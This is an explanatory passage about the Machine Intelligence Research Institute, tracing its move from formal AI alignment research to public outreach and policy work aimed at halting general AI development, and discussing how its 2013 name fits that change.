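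According to the EA Forum, MIRI's mission was once to make advanced AI safer and more reliable by giving designers formal methods for building and analysing it. MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. According to its *Technical Governance* page, its current focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. MIRI wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

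By October 2026 MIRI was also running AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and maintaining a memo for policymakers on what Chinese officials had said about governing AI. The heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees had called for a possible slowdown, and MIRI saw this as an opening.

### How well the 2013 name fits

MIRI's history page mentions the change of name in one sentence and does not explain it. It describes the founders' aim in 2000 as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It calls the work that followed "ASI alignment", noting that the term came more than a decade later, and does not use the words "Friendly AI".

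In 2013, researchers advised MIRI to choose a general name because an organisation's work can change. The advice has turned out well, because the institute moved from logic to drafting treaties without needing another name, and "Research" covers both. A name built on "Friendly AI" or "alignment" would have described a programme that MIRI now pursues only on a small scale.

The name now fits the institute's opinions less well. Fox worried in 2013 that it was too broad, and a stranger might now reasonably take the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for one of the organisations it wants to stop. MIRI chose a neutral name partly to suit the researchers it hoped to hire. Its audience today is mainly legislators and the public, and it has given its recent projects much blunter names.
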